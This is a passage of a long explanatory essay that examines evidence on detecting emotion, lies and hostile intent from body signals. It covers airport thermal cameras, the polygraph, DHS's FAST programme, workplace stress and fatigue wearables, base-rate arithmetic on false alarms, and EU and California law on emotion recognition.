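The people most likely to get a false label are often missing from the research. The test of pulse sensors excluded anyone taking medicines that affect heart rate, and its participants had an average age of 26. The threat study had 69 young adult participants, 51 of them women, with an average age of 21. All reported no history of psychiatric or neurological disorders.

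Thermal research has similar gaps. When Ordun and colleagues compared experiments, they found very few details about race or ethnicity. In one exception, researchers reported that nine of their 19 participants were of Chinese ethnicity. Only one of the databases that Ordun's team reviewed appeared to include children. Researchers who don't record ethnicity cannot check whether their system makes more mistakes with one ethnic group than another, so there has been little opportunity to test the claim that thermal imaging reduces racial bias.

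For the FEEL benchmark of sweat and pulse data, Singh and colleagues used eight datasets to test how well models trained on one sex worked on the other. For arousal, F1 scores were between about 0.50 and 0.56 whether models were tested on the same sex or the other. For valence, scores were about 0.70 on the other sex but only 0.47 to 0.55 on the same sex. Tests between age groups gave a similar result for valence.

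Singh's team concludes that what models learn about valence transfers well between groups. But it would be odd if a model trained on men recognised valence in women better than in other men. The uneven choice of models that affected the benchmark's real-life results may also explain this gap.

The age comparison also provides little evidence about people in their sixties, because its "young" group was 18 to 25 and its "old" group was everyone older. The analysis did not cover culture or health.

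Even a reliable transfer score would not show whether a detector is fair. A model could have the same F1 for men and women while wrongly labelling calm women "stressed" twice as often as calm men, if it also missed stressed men more often than stressed women. Developers would have to report false alarms and missed cases separately for each group to reveal such a difference.

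## What happened when public bodies screened people by body signals?

During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments used thermal cameras to pick out people with a fever. The cameras raised an alarm when a face looked warmer than a set limit. Ordun and colleagues note that companies in Britain, China, Italy, Australia and the United States offered systems that combined this check with face recognition. They cite Van Natta and colleagues, who asked why a check for infection needed to identify people.

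A fever is a rise in the body's core temperature, but a thermal camera measures skin temperature. In the Mexican study of resting faces, forehead temperatures averaged 33.8 °C with a standard deviation of 0.8 °C. If a fever warmed the forehead by 1.5 °C on average and left the spread unchanged, an alarm set at 35.0 °C would catch about 65% of people with a fever and wrongly stop about 7% of those without one. These figures are only an illustration, and results would probably be worse in a draughty doorway than in the study's temperature-controlled room. No alarm setting could detect infected people who had no fever, and many people with Covid-19 never had one.

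A building that already has a suitable thermal camera for fever screening may need only new software to screen for emotion. Ordun and colleagues expected emotion screening to follow, but they were not describing a system in use. However, a fever can warm the skin by a degree or more for days, whereas the emotional responses described earlier change skin temperature by about a quarter of a degree and pass within minutes. A guard can also check a fever alarm with a thermometer, but no instrument can confirm that a passenger is afraid or show why.

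### A camera for detecting lies

The idea of scanning travellers' faces for heat predates the pandemic. In January 2002, less than four months after the September 11 attacks, Ioannis Pavlidis of Honeywell Laboratories and Norman Eberhardt and James Levine of the Mayo Clinic reported in *Nature* that a thermal camera could detect lies from warming around the eyes. According to The Independent, the inventors believed airports could use it to check quickly whether people were answering security questions honestly.

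HealthDay's *The Flushed Face of Falsehood* (2002) describes the experiment at the US Department of Defense Polygraph Institute. Eight randomly chosen volunteers stabbed a mannequin, "stole" $20 and then denied it. Another twelve knew nothing about the crime and truthfully said so. A camera that could detect temperature changes of 0.025 °C filmed the skin around the volunteers' eyes before and after they were asked, "Did you steal the $20?" They also took a polygraph test, the traditional lie-detector test, which records bodily changes such as heart rate, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions.

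The camera method correctly identified six of the eight thieves and eleven of the twelve innocent people. The polygraph also identified six thieves but cleared only eight of the innocent. The camera therefore classified just three more people correctly, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by an American scientific advisory body, found worse problems. The experiment began with 30 trainees at an army base. The researchers dropped five for being uncooperative or for other problem behaviour, leaving 12 liars and 13 truth tellers. The *Nature* article covered only 20 of these people, omitting four liars and one truth teller, and did not explain how the 20 were chosen. Depending on its results for the four missing liars, the camera could have caught anywhere from six to ten of the 12. The article also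 gave no rule for how much warming counted as a lie, so nobody else could apply the method.

The Polygraph Institute analysed the recordings itself, using an accuracy index called A. This is the probability that a randomly chosen liar looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen truth teller, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The thermal signals alone scored 0.70, the polygraph 0.88, and the two together 0.92. Facial heat may therefore have added a little to the polygraph, but it was a poor replacement for it. The combined score is uncertain because nobody checked it on people outside the original sample. The National Research Council concluded that the study provided no acceptable scientific evidence for using facial thermal imaging to detect deception.

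The psychologist John Furedy (2002) objected, in an unpublished letter to *Nature*, that the researchers had validated their method only against the polygraph, itself a doubtful standard. He was only partly right, because the researchers had assigned the thefts and knew who was lying. David Lykken, a polygraph expert interviewed by HealthDay, made a more serious criticism. He argued that guilty and innocent suspects will show the same bodily reaction when asked about a crime. The camera cleared eleven of twelve innocent volunteers, which seems to contradict him, but those volunteers had never heard of the theft and faced no punishment. An innocent person under real suspicion has a lot to fear from the question.

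Differences between people, a general problem in emotion recognition, affected later research. Hessler and Abouelenien, in *Using Thermal Images and Physiological Features to Model Human Behavior* (2018), describe a study by Rajoub and Zwiggelaar that also looked at the skin around the eyes. A classifier fitted to each person separately detected lies with 87% accuracy, but one trained on other people did poorly. Fitting a classifier to one person requires recording their known true and false answers first, which an interrogator might be able to do but a border guard who meets a traveller for two minutes cannot. Results also differ on where to measure, since a later experiment found the forehead more informative than the area around the eyes.

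The most relevant test was in an international airport's departure hall. For *Thermal Imaging as a Lie Detection Tool at Airports*, Warmelink, Vrij and colleagues (2011) interviewed 51 passengers who either told the truth or lied about their coming trip. The liars' skin warmed during the interview, while the truth tellers' temperature stayed constant. The researchers used this difference to classify each passenger and compared the results with the judgements of the interviewers, who did not use the thermal recordings.

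| Method | Truth tellers classified correctly | Liars classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal camera | 64% | 69% |
| Interviewers | 72% | 77% |
| Both together | Same as interviewers alone | Same as interviewers alone |

The difference in average temperature was real, but it would have been of little use to an airport. The method wrongly classified 36% of honest passengers as liars, and it added nothing to what the interviewers could already judge by talking to people. With only 51 passengers, the exact percentages are uncertain. The experiment is also weak evidence about smugglers or terrorists, who would have far more at stake. Honest travellers who feared that an officer did not believe them would also have far more at stake.

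### Can people fake a bodily response?

A person can mislead a detector without being able to lower their heart rate on request. Few people can do that, though anyone can smile on request, so there is some truth in the claim by Ordun and colleagues that people cannot fake a physiological response.

In a common version of the polygraph test, the examiner compares a person's reaction to a question about the crime with their reaction to a comparison question. Suppose a thief's skin conductance rises by 2 units at "Did you steal the money?" and by 1 unit at the comparison question. The stronger reaction to the first question suggests guilt. But if he secretly bites his tongue during the comparison question and the reaction there rises to 3 units, he looks innocent, even though his reaction to the question about the theft hasn't changed.

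MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020) lists biting one's tongue, stepping on a tack and thinking about one's worst fear as ways to beat the polygraph. The National Research Council states that people can consciously alter every signal the polygraph measures, and that some of these tricks apparently work under some laboratory conditions. It is less certain that they would fool an examiner trained to spot them. The research did not show whether innocent people could use them to clear themselves.

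These findings concern the polygraph, but there is little reason to expect facial temperature to be immune. Someone who knows that a camera measures changes from a resting level can try to disturb that level, for instance by exercising or drinking coffee beforehand. People can't prepare for a remote camera they don't know about, but that advantage disappears once an airport uses the camera every day. The people the airport most wants to catch are also the most likely to practise disturbing the reading, while a nervous tourist has no reason to.

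### The search for hostile intent

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran a programme called Future Attribute Screening Technology (FAST), which sought signs of "malintent", its term for the intention to cause harm, in people who were not suspected of anything. DHS planned to collect video, sound, heart signals, breathing, electrodermal activity and pheromones, according to the department's 2008 privacy assessment, as cited by EPIC, an American privacy organisation. An early version also had people stand on a balance board made for a Nintendo games console to measure changes in posture.

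An algorithm was meant to turn these signals into what a DHS document calls an "objective recommendation for secondary screening". A guard would then decide what to do.

DHS began with laboratory trials. In 2008, *New Scientist* reported one with 140 volunteers, some of whom were told to act suspiciously. A Slashdot post by holy_calamity, *Homeland Security Department Testing "Pre-Crime" Detector*, quotes a DHS spokesman who put accuracy at "about 78%" for malintent and 80% for deception. By 2011 the department was claiming about 70%, according to Weinberger's *Terrorist 'Pre-crime' Detector Field Tested in U.S.*

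These percentages mean little without the number of errors in each group. If only 30 of the 140 volunteers had been told to act suspiciously, a program that cleared everybody would have been right 79% of the time. On his website, the security specialist Bruce Schneier quotes an article that makes a similar point about the 70% (*Criminal Intent Prescreening and the Base Rate Fallacy*, 2012). According to the article, the figure could mean that FAST was right about 70% of all the people it observed. If the error rate were the same for everyone, FAST would then flag 30,000 of every 100,000 innocent travellers. The figure could instead mean that FAST detected 70% of the people with hostile intent, which would not show how many innocent people it flagged.

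The volunteers were also a poor substitute for terrorists. Tom Ormerod, a psychologist at Lancaster University, told Weinberger that role-playing might not represent the real thing, and that passengers and screeners behave differently when they know about a test. He also said that even a fingerprint check at immigration raises the heart rate of most legitimate travellers. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists rejected the basic idea, saying nobody had shown that malicious intent has a unique bodily signature. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US military, had reached a similar view in 2008. Scientific American's *Airport security* quotes the group as finding no scientific evidence for detecting or inferring "future behavior, including intent".

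DHS completed a first round of field tests in March 2011 at a large venue in the northeastern United States. It would not name the venue, and said only that it was not an airport and that the results were still being analysed. Ormerod welcomed the attempt to gather evidence before adopting the technology, and DHS did better on this point than in its earlier programmes. But EPIC reports that DHS did not carry out a new privacy assessment before the field test and later refused to publish the results. The records DHS eventually released include an assessment dated December 2011, nine months after the first round ended.

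Accounts of how FAST ended differ. MIT Technology Review reports that DHS wound the programme down in 2011. Three researchers told the magazine that it had never really got started, because officials could not agree whether to rely on the psychologist Paul Ekman's disputed theory that brief facial movements reveal hidden feelings. However, EPIC noticed new contracting activity related to FAST in 2014, asked for the records and sued for them in February 2015. DHS produced its final batch of documents that May. The programme may have continued in some form after 2011, but outsiders cannot judge whether it worked because its field results have been kept secret.

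### Borders, police and prisons

The polygraph remains by far the most common way for public bodies to judge people by their body signals. In 2020, MIT Technology Review put its use at more than 2.5 million screenings a year, including tests of job applicants by the US Department of Justice, the Department of Defense and the CIA. In Britain, some convicted offenders have to take it after leaving prison. New Humanist's *Lie detector tests are bogus* mentions one who went back to prison for not complying with the test and three who went back because of what they revealed during it. In those three cases, the authorities acted on what the person said rather than on a pulse or sweat reading, and the person may have talked because they believed the test worked.

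Police forces have also tried a newer system, EyeDetect, which measures how much the pupils widen during questioning. The autonomic nervous system controls pupil size, just as it controls sweating. Hot Air's *The race to create a perfect lie detector* (2019) reports that Northumbria police in England were testing EyeDetect as a way to measure the rehabilitation of sex offenders, and that dozens of American police departments were customers. Its maker, Converus, claims about 85% accuracy, based on studies with at most 150 people. Charles Honts, a psychologist on the company's advisory board, told MIT Technology Review that he would be reluctant to use it in the field until other laboratories had replicated the results.

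Two well-known border projects relied mainly on other evidence. The European Union's iBorderCtrl, which researchers tested on volunteers in Greece, Hungary and Latvia, looked for signs of lying in facial movements. An American kiosk called AVATAR analysed faces, posture and voices. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, used ordinary cameras to trial emotion recognition at stations.

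### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Screening differs from a police interview because almost everyone screened is innocent. The National Research Council illustrates the effect of this with a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumes a polygraph test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than the evidence supports.

If the examiners set the test to catch eight of the ten spies, 1,606 employees will fail it. Eight of those are spies and 1,598 are loyal. The number of loyal people flagged for each spy found is

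(false alarm rate × loyal employees) / (detection rate × spies) = (0.16 × 9,990) / (0.8 × 10) ≈ 200

An employee who fails therefore has only a 0.5% chance of being a spy. The imaginary wristband that detected fear had the same problem of reverse inference.

The examiners can reduce the false alarms by requiring a stronger reaction before they fail anyone. With the Council's stricter threshold, only 41 employees fail, but 39 of them are loyal and eight of the ten spies pass. The test classifies over 99.5% of employees correctly, which is less than the 99.9% the examiners would get right by clearing everybody.

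The table adds a threshold between these two and repeats the calculation for the thermal signals from the 2002 experiment, which had an accuracy index of 0.70. The added rows are based on the assumption that the scores of spies and loyal employees follow bell curves of equal width. The same assumption closely reproduces the Council's own figures.

| Test | Spies found, out of 10 | Loyal employees flagged | Loyal employees flagged per spy found |
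|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph, sensitive threshold | 8 | 1,598 | 200 |
| Polygraph, middle threshold | 5 | about 350 | 70 |
| Polygraph, strict threshold | 2 | 39 | 20 |
| Thermal camera, sensitive threshold | 8 | about 5,400 | about 670 |
| Thermal camera, middle threshold | 5 | about 2,300 | about 460 |
| Thermal camera, strict threshold | 2 | about 570 | about 280 |

To catch eight spies, the thermal camera would have to flag more than half of the staff. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To catch eight spies while flagging no more than eight loyal people, the security service would need a test that wrongly flagged about one loyal employee in 1,250. The polygraph in this example wrongly flags one in six.

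A person flagged at an airport is much less likely to be a real threat than one flagged at a weapons laboratory. If ten in a million travellers were hiding a serious plan, and a camera performed as well as it did in Warmelink and colleagues' study, it would flag about seven of the ten. It would also flag 360,000 innocent travellers, more than 50,000 for each person it correctly flagged.

Supporters can fairly reply that a positive result need not be treated as proof of guilt. Doctors also use imperfect screening tests, then give a better test to people who screen positive. The National Research Council points out that the polygraph has no such follow-up, and repeating the polygraph is not an adequate substitute. If the errors in a second test were independent of those in the first, retesting would reduce the number of loyal employees flagged from 1,598 to about 256 and still catch six spies.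 But someone who reacts strongly to an accusation the first time will probably do so again, so many of the same innocent people would fail twice.

The Council also accepts that polygraph screening may deter spies and prompt confessions. These benefits depend on people believing in the test, whether or not it is accurate. A camera that nobody notices would not have these effects, but a visible one might, even if it were a convincing fake.

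### What a false flag costs

For most passengers, a false flag would mean a few minutes of questions from a guard. If FAST flagged 30,000 innocent travellers a day at a large airport and each interview took five minutes, the airport would need 2,500 hours of staff time a day. With that many people to question, guards would soon rush the interviews or ignore the alarms.

A flag can also lead to more than a few minutes' delay, because it gives officers a reason to look for more. In an American airport programme in which officers watched travellers for suspicious behaviour without using sensors, officers in Philadelphia singled out a student from Pomona College. Screeners had found flash cards with Arabic words in his bag, along with a book they considered critical of US foreign policy. He was studying Arabic. The police handcuffed him and held him for four hours, and FBI agents questioned him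 before releasing him without charge. A false alarm from a sensor could lead to the same treatment, and a guard might trust it more than a colleague's hunch.

An innocent person has no good way to disprove a finding that they intend to commit a crime. Someone accused of carrying a knife can open their bag, but Schneier asks how anyone could clear themselves of a crime they have not yet committed. Protesting may raise the person's pulse further. Some innocent people may also be flagged more often than others. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups, and truthful people whom others believe to be guilty, may react to a polygraph test in the way examiners expect of liars. Frequent stops by guards could therefore make a traveller more likely to set off the alarm.

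Emmanuel Mervilus's case shows what can happen when a court takes body signals as proof. In 2006, police in New Jersey accused him of robbing a man at knifepoint. MIT Technology Review recounts that he offered to take a polygraph test to prove his innocence, but his mother died in the days before it. He was distraught and failed the test, and the police refused his request to retake it. At his trial, the officer who had tested him called the device a reliable "truth indicator". The jury convicted him and the judge sentenced him to 11 years. An appeals court found that misplaced faith in the polygraph had swayed the jurors, and it overturned his conviction in 2011, after he had served more than three years. A second jury acquitted him after 40 minutes.

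The Mervilus case was a criminal investigation, not mass screening, and the victim had also identified him from a distance. But grief and fear affected the signals in a way that would also mislead a thermal camera or a wristband, and nobody at the first trial corrected for them. Such errors rarely come to light, because a guilty person who passes has no reason to say so and some innocent people confess after failing. The records of a screening programme can therefore make it look more accurate than it is.

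Screening can also harm the organisation that relies on it. The Council warns that false suspicion may drive skilled people out of security work, and that too much confidence in the test may lead managers to relax their other checks. With the strict threshold, eight of the ten imaginary spies pass, and their employer could take that as evidence of their loyalty.

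## What happens to workers who are monitored in this way?

An employer can record the same worker every working day, whereas an airport camera records a traveller for a few minutes. The employer also decides the worker's pay and promotion. The best-documented body sensors at work are designed to detect tiredness, not emotion. Most products marketed as detecting workers' feelings analyse faces, voices and text rather than data from body sensors.

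### In use, on trial and on paper

SmartCap is a band of EEG sensors that fits inside a hard hat or cap and warns wearers when they are getting too tired. The legal scholar Nita Farahany reported in 2023 that more than 5,000 companies in mining, construction, trucking, aviation and rail used it (cited in Gelman, *Your Brain Clocks In*, 2026). That figure doesn't show how many workers wear the band, or for how long. The company Emotiv makes EEG earbuds that detect flagging attention and prompt the wearer to take a break.

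SmartCap states in its marketing that the customer, meaning the employer, owns the data. *AB 1883* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill to restrict workplace surveillance, quotes this and calls the accuracy of such tools "an open question".

Emotion products are also in use, but those described in The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows* analyse job interview videos, call-centre audio and chats. Unions told the California committee that one voice program prompted call-centre staff to sound happier and reported to supervisors who had needed the most prompts. Employers could easily use a stress score from a wristband in the same way.

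Nobody seems to have a reliable count of employers that use emotion recognition. *Emotion-tracking AI on the job* (2024), from the University of Michigan School of Information, puts the share of large American employers that use it at over 50%. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) cites an estimate by the consulting firm Gartner that nearly two thirds of large American companies monitor employees in some way, including by tracking keystrokes and location. If both are right, about three quarters of the companies that monitor their staff also use emotion recognition, which seems high. Neither figure shows how many use body sensors.

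Framery, a Finnish company that makes soundproof phone booths for open-plan offices, ran the clearest office trial of a contactless sensor, but the trial did not lead to a product. In 2024, Gulf News' *Stressed at work* reported that Framery's engineers had put sensors in the seats to measure heart and breathing rates. According to ERE's *The man on a mission*, the company planned to collect stress data anonymously and let personnel managers compare it with staff surveys.

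Framery says it tested the system only on its own premises and decided early on never to sell it for booths or offices, because it could not be sure that its customers' staff had agreed to have their heart rate measured. It still considers the invention valuable and suggests using it in consumer products. Framery says the system measures stress without a baseline for each person. Averaging over many visitors would reduce the effect of differences between people, but not the effect of conditions that affect everyone, such as a hot week or a booth at the top of a staircase.

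Patent filings go much further than the products. Biometric Update's *Microsoft and Samsung show work on health biometrics in patent filings* describes a Microsoft application that would combine heart rate and blood pressure from wearables with information from Microsoft Office to produce an "anxiety score", which could prompt an employee to take a break. The Daily Upside's *Microsoft wants to know how you're doing* points out that managers could easily use the same data to study their employees' productivity and mental health.

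According to The Daily Upside's *Snap patent brings emotion detection to workplace surveillance*, a patent filing by Snap, the company behind Snapchat, describes software that would infer tiredness, stress, anger or disrespect from a worker's face and voice and enter them in the employee's record. The filing already covers use by management, who could consult the record when deciding whom to promote or lay off.

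Other recent patent filings have little to do with body signals. Amazon's and Nvidia's concern voice and audio. Meta's, published in July 2026, describes a consumer wearable that would estimate mood from speech, laughter, sighs and daily activities. eWeek's *Meta Patent Describes AI Wearable That Could Track Emotions* reports Meta's position that a filing is no evidence of a coming product, which is fair, since most patents never lead to one. The filings are evidence of what companies think employers might buy, but none shows that a worker has been scored.

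### Why tiredness is easier to check than emotion

Employers have their strongest case for monitoring where a tired worker could kill someone, such as the driver of a 200-tonne mining truck. Whether psychologists agree about the nature of emotion hardly matters when the danger is that the driver will fall asleep. Business groups that opposed the California bill said it should allow uses such as in-vehicle tools that detect unsafe driving.

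Researchers can also test a fatigue detector without relying on people's descriptions of how they feel. They can keep volunteers awake for 24 hours, so they know who should be tired and roughly how tired, then count missed signals in a reaction-time test, measure how long the eyes stay shut, or record how often a car leaves its lane in a simulator. EEG is well suited to this because brain activity changes in known ways as people fall asleep, and sleep clinics routinely rely on those changes. Researchers have no comparable measure of whether someone feels resentful in a meeting.

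The cause matters less when a system detects drowsiness than when it detects stress. A driver whose eyes are closing needs to stop, whether the reason is a bad night's sleep, cold medicine or a dull road. But a manager who sees a worker labelled "stressed" cannot respond sensibly without knowing whether the cause was the workload, an illness or climbing stairs.

Fatigue can be tested, but that doesn't mean a particular product has passed a good test. SmartCap's maker calls its measurements "highly accurate". *Workplace wearables* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a review by David Mendes and colleagues of 60 studies of devices that monitor movement, body signals and surroundings. The review found that wearables can help detect hazards, but that evidence of a lasting fall in accidents is limited. Employers are still trying the technology out. In June 2026, the National Safety Council, an American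 safety organisation, awarded grants to help them pilot fatigue detection (Occupational Health & Safety, *NSC Awards Grants to Advance Workplace Fatigue Prevention Technologies*, 2026).

An Australian mining company found that brainwave headbands helped to cut fatigue-related accidents to almost zero, according to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*. This is the most impressive result, but one company's experience is weak evidence. Serious accidents are rare, and a mine that averages two a year will have none in about one year out of seven by luck alone. Companies also tend to buy safety equipment after a bad year, and may change shift patterns at the same time. A better test would give headbands to some crews and not to others.

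Accidents are the right outcome to measure, because monitoring can improve one kind of safety and worsen another. The same article describes a 2020 study in which electronically monitored truck drivers were less likely to exceed the daily limit on driving hours but more likely to crash, perhaps because they hurried to finish within the limit.

As in security screening, false alarms can outnumber correct ones. If a driver on a ten-hour shift is dangerously drowsy for six of the 600 minutes, a device that checks every minute, catches 90% of the drowsy minutes and wrongly flags 2% of the others will raise about five correct alarms and twelve false ones. This may be acceptable in the cab, because a false alarm only irritates the driver for a moment, while missing real drowsiness could be fatal.

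Alarms that are accurate enough to warn a driver can be too inaccurate for a manager to use in an appraisal. Even a fully alert driver would get about 12 alarms in a shift, compared with about 17 for the drowsy driver, and on any one day that difference could easily be due to chance. A manager who disciplined drivers for more than 15 alarms would punish some who had been awake throughout.

### Police officers in virtual reality

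Public employers are also experimenting with body sensors, particularly in training. In an experiment published in 2026, eleven active-duty police officers in Canada put on virtual-reality headsets and met a virtual person with symptoms of early psychosis. The scene calmed down or escalated depending on what the officer did. A mask recorded the officers' facial muscle activity, and a wearable device recorded their pulse and sweat.

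Officers' heart rates were higher during the scene than at baseline, and skin conductance rose for most of them. Some facial muscles were more active during the part of the scene involving a door. Officers who drew their weapons in the calmer version showed more signs of negative emotion, and those who scored well at de-escalation had a pattern of heart rate variability that the researchers considered healthier.

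The researchers rightly call these findings exploratory. If eleven officers are split into two groups by how they behaved, the smaller group has at most five people. Seven muscle channels at three moments already give 21 measurements, and without correction about one of them would pass the usual 5% test by chance. Officers also talk a lot when calming someone down, and talking moves some of the muscles that the mask recorded.

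Movement also makes it harder to infer stress from heart rate. *Virtual reality training for police officers* compared 237 Dutch officers in virtual and real-life exercises. Both maximum heart rate and average physical activity were higher in the real-life exercises, so the higher heart rate doesn't show that those exercises were more stressful.

*Psychophysiological insights and user perspectives* (Muñoz, Lavoie and Pope, 2024) describes an earlier Canadian experiment that measured heart activity and sweat in ten officers with special weapons training during one session of 7 to 12 minutes. Together, the two experiments cover at most 21 officers. Neither design can show whether a reading taken while an officer wears a headset predicts how that officer will behave on a real call.

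The virtual-reality training itself is already in use. York Regional Police's *Virtual Reality Helps Officers Respond to Those in Crisis with Compassion, Calmness* describes such a course, which Ontario law requires. It is meant to teach officers to talk to people in crisis, which they can learn without wearing sensors.

In *Calibrating Stress As A Physiology-Driven Approach to VR Training*, Uhl, Jaspers and Fankhänel (2026) propose converting military trainees' heart rate, electrodermal activity and eye movements into measures of stress on an instructor's screen. This is a more sensible setting for such readings than an open-plan office, because the instructor knows what is happening in the scene, can watch the trainee move, and can ask about a strange reading afterwards. Someone who read the number in a personnel file two years later would lack most of that information.

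### What monitoring does to people

Reasonable evidence indicates that being monitored at work is stressful, but little of it comes from workers wearing sensors. Research on emotion recognition at work has mostly relied on asking people what they expect. The table summarises four studies described by Scientific American, by UMSI and in *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (2025), an Interactions article by Nazanin Andalibi of the University of Michigan.

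| Research | Participants | Main result | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravid's 2022 meta-analysis of monitoring | Over 23,000 people in laboratories and workplaces | More stress, no link with performance | Measured effects, mostly without body sensors |
| Canadian survey, 2024 | Over 3,500 workers | Those who felt watched reported more stress and less autonomy | Reported experience |
| Survey on emotion recognition by Corvite, Roemmich, Rosenberg and Andalibi | 395 American adults | 51% raised privacy concerns, 36% wrong inferences and 33% unjust decisions | Mostly expectations |
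| Interviews by Pyle, Roemmich and Andalibi | 14 American job seekers | Complaints of unfairness and of having to display emotions unnaturally | Experience of automated job interviews |

Ravid's analysis is the strongest evidence of actual harm. Stress tended to rise with every type of monitoring, whether subtle or obvious. The Canadian result is consistent with this but harder to interpret, because people already under pressure may be quicker to notice that they are being watched. If monitoring does cause stress, a stress sensor will partly measure the stress it causes. An employer could check whether this happens by giving the same questionnaire to teams that wear the sensors and similar teams that don't.

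Corvite and colleagues gave 395 people hypothetical scenarios. Of these, 289 came from a sample meant to represent the American population. The other 106 were people of colour, trans and nonbinary people, and people living with mental illness, whom the researchers thought more likely to be harmed. The combined percentages therefore don't describe American workers as a whole. About a third of the participants saw no benefit for themselves. Others mentioned better support or safety, but they had concerns too.

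A common fear was having to perform for the software. Sociologists call it emotional labour when a job requires people to manage their feelings or how they show them, as flight attendants do when they smile at rude passengers. One participant expected to spend "a massive amount of energy masking even when alone in my office". Andalibi writes that workers report anxiety, distraction and worse performance from emotional surveillance. But a survey about hypothetical scenarios cannot measure a fall in performance, so this is better read as the workers' prediction. It is plausible and consistent with what Ravid found about stress.

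Body sensors may change how workers try to influence the software. Smiling won't lower their stress scores, so someone who wanted a low score would have to skip coffee, avoid the stairs, stay out of arguments or find excuses to take the band off. Some would probably stop trying to influence the score and just worry about it. Nobody appears to have studied which of these happens.

Workers fear harm from emotion recognition, but the companies that develop and sell it expect benefits. Roemmich and colleagues examined public information from 229 vendors of emotion recognition for employment, and Boyd and Andalibi read 86 patent applications. Between them, the vendors and patent applicants promised fairer hiring, better performance and happier staff. The applicants also proposed using the results to decide on promotions and dismissals, which gives workers who know this good reason to stay on guard.

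Most people seem to oppose emotion recognition at work. InternetUA's *На роботі можуть стежити за кожною вашою реакцією* (2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, cites a Pew Research Center finding that about 70% of respondents were against it. Their opposition may depend on the purpose. For example, people might accept a drowsiness alarm in a truck more readily than a mood score in an office.

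The effects of monitoring also depend on how employers explain it. Ravid found that workers who understood how their employer monitored them, and what the data was for, felt more fairly treated and were more satisfied with their jobs. In a 2024 study of remote workers on the freelancing website Upwork, the productivity of top performers fell by nearly 20% after they were allowed to switch off monitoring software but weren't told why. It didn't fall among those who were told that this was a reward for good work. This is some evidence that monitoring can help productivity, but also that a brief explanation from a manager can keep productivity up without it.

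### One wristband, two kinds of harm

Leila, an imaginary call-centre worker, wears a wristband that scores stress from her pulse. Her employer keeps the weekly score in her personnel file, much as Snap's filing proposes for emotions inferred from the face. The software is better than many because it compares her only with herself. Her heart rate at work averages 72 beats a minute, and her hourly averages have a standard deviation of 6. The software marks an hour as "stressed" if her average is more than 10 beats above her usual 72, which happens in about 5% of hours, or two hours in a 40-hour week.

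Then Leila becomes pregnant. Pregnancy raises the resting heart rate, and hers goes up by 8 beats a minute. The software now marks an hour as stressed if her heart rate is at least 2 beats above her new average, which happens in about 37% of her hours, or 15 a week. She feels no more stressed than before, and her work is as good as ever. At her appraisal, her manager compares her 15 stressed hours a week with a colleague's two and promotes the colleague.

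Leila would find this hard to challenge. To explain her pulse, she would have to tell her manager she was pregnant, perhaps before she had told her family. She might also never learn that the score had played a part.

Suppose the supplier fixes the fault that made her raised pulse look like stress and lost her a promotion. The new software distinguishes a steady rise over several weeks from a bad afternoon, and it adjusts her normal level to 80. Her stress score correctly drops back to two hours a week. But her file now contains an accurate record of a lasting change in her body, and a manager who looked at the graph could guess the reason and deny her the next promotion.

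Monitoring could reveal illness and distress in the same way. If Leila had lost the pregnancy, a wristband that could detect distress would reveal to her employer that something terrible had happened in her private life. Today's devices track reported stress poorly in daily life, so a wrong score is the more likely danger. A more accurate product would produce fewer wrong scores but expose more of workers' private lives. Showing the score only to Leila and keeping no copy for her employer would avoid most of both dangers.

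There appears to be no documented case of a wristband harming a worker in either way. But companies already use fatigue bands, and the records could be misused. Gelman, a lawyer who writes about compensation for injured workers, expects them to be used in disputes. If a worker falls from a scaffold, the employer's lawyers could use a low alertness score from a few minutes earlier to argue that the worker's own condition caused the accident. The supplier chose the threshold for a low score in order to trigger safety warnings, and nobody has validated it as evidence of blame.

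An accurate EEG record could also reveal a neurological or psychiatric condition that the worker didn't know about, and an insurer could argue for paying less. The supplier usually holds the raw recordings. The worker typically has no contract with the supplier, no access to the recordings and no practical way to question the algorithm.

These are predictions rather than reports of actual cases. Gelman thinks the records could also help workers. Workers who believe that rotating shifts damaged their hearts have often struggled to prove it, and a dated record of strain on every shift would be powerful evidence. But the employer could use the same record in its defence if it showed that the strain began before the shift or peaked at home.

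Farahany worries about pay negotiations in which a supervisor offers a 2% raise and the employee's earbuds quietly register that the employee is satisfied. The tests described earlier give little reason to think earbuds could do this reliably. A supervisor who believed they could might still refuse to offer more, and a disappointed employee would not know why.

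## What does the law prohibit, and what does it still allow?

An employer in the European Union who put Leila's stress scores in her personnel file would probably be breaking the law. The EU's AI Act, which has applied in stages since February 2025, prohibits most emotion recognition at work and in education. California passed a workplace ban in 2026. Neither ban protects travellers or customers, and both use terms such as "emotion", "fatigue" and "neural data" that are hard to apply to a pulse or the temperature of a nose.

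### What the EU counts as emotion recognition

Under the AI Act, an AI system counts as emotion recognition if it is meant to work out what people feel or intend from their biometric data. Software that infers anger from the wording of an email is not covered, because wording is not biometric data. Most systems that infer emotions from body signals are covered, because the Act defines biometric data to include physical, physiological and behavioural characteristics. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, give heartbeats, ECG and EEG as examples. The guidelines don't mention sweat or skin temperature, but both are physiological.

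A manufacturer could still dispute this. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, data is biometric only if it can be used to identify a particular person or confirm their identity, and skin conductance could not identify a worker. The Commission says this condition doesn't apply under the AI Act. But the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, points out in *Red Lines under EU AI Act* that the Act's preamble calls for reading "biometric data" in the light of the GDPR. If a court did so, a wristband that recorded only sweat might escape the ban. The Commission's guidelines would not settle the matter, because they are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*.

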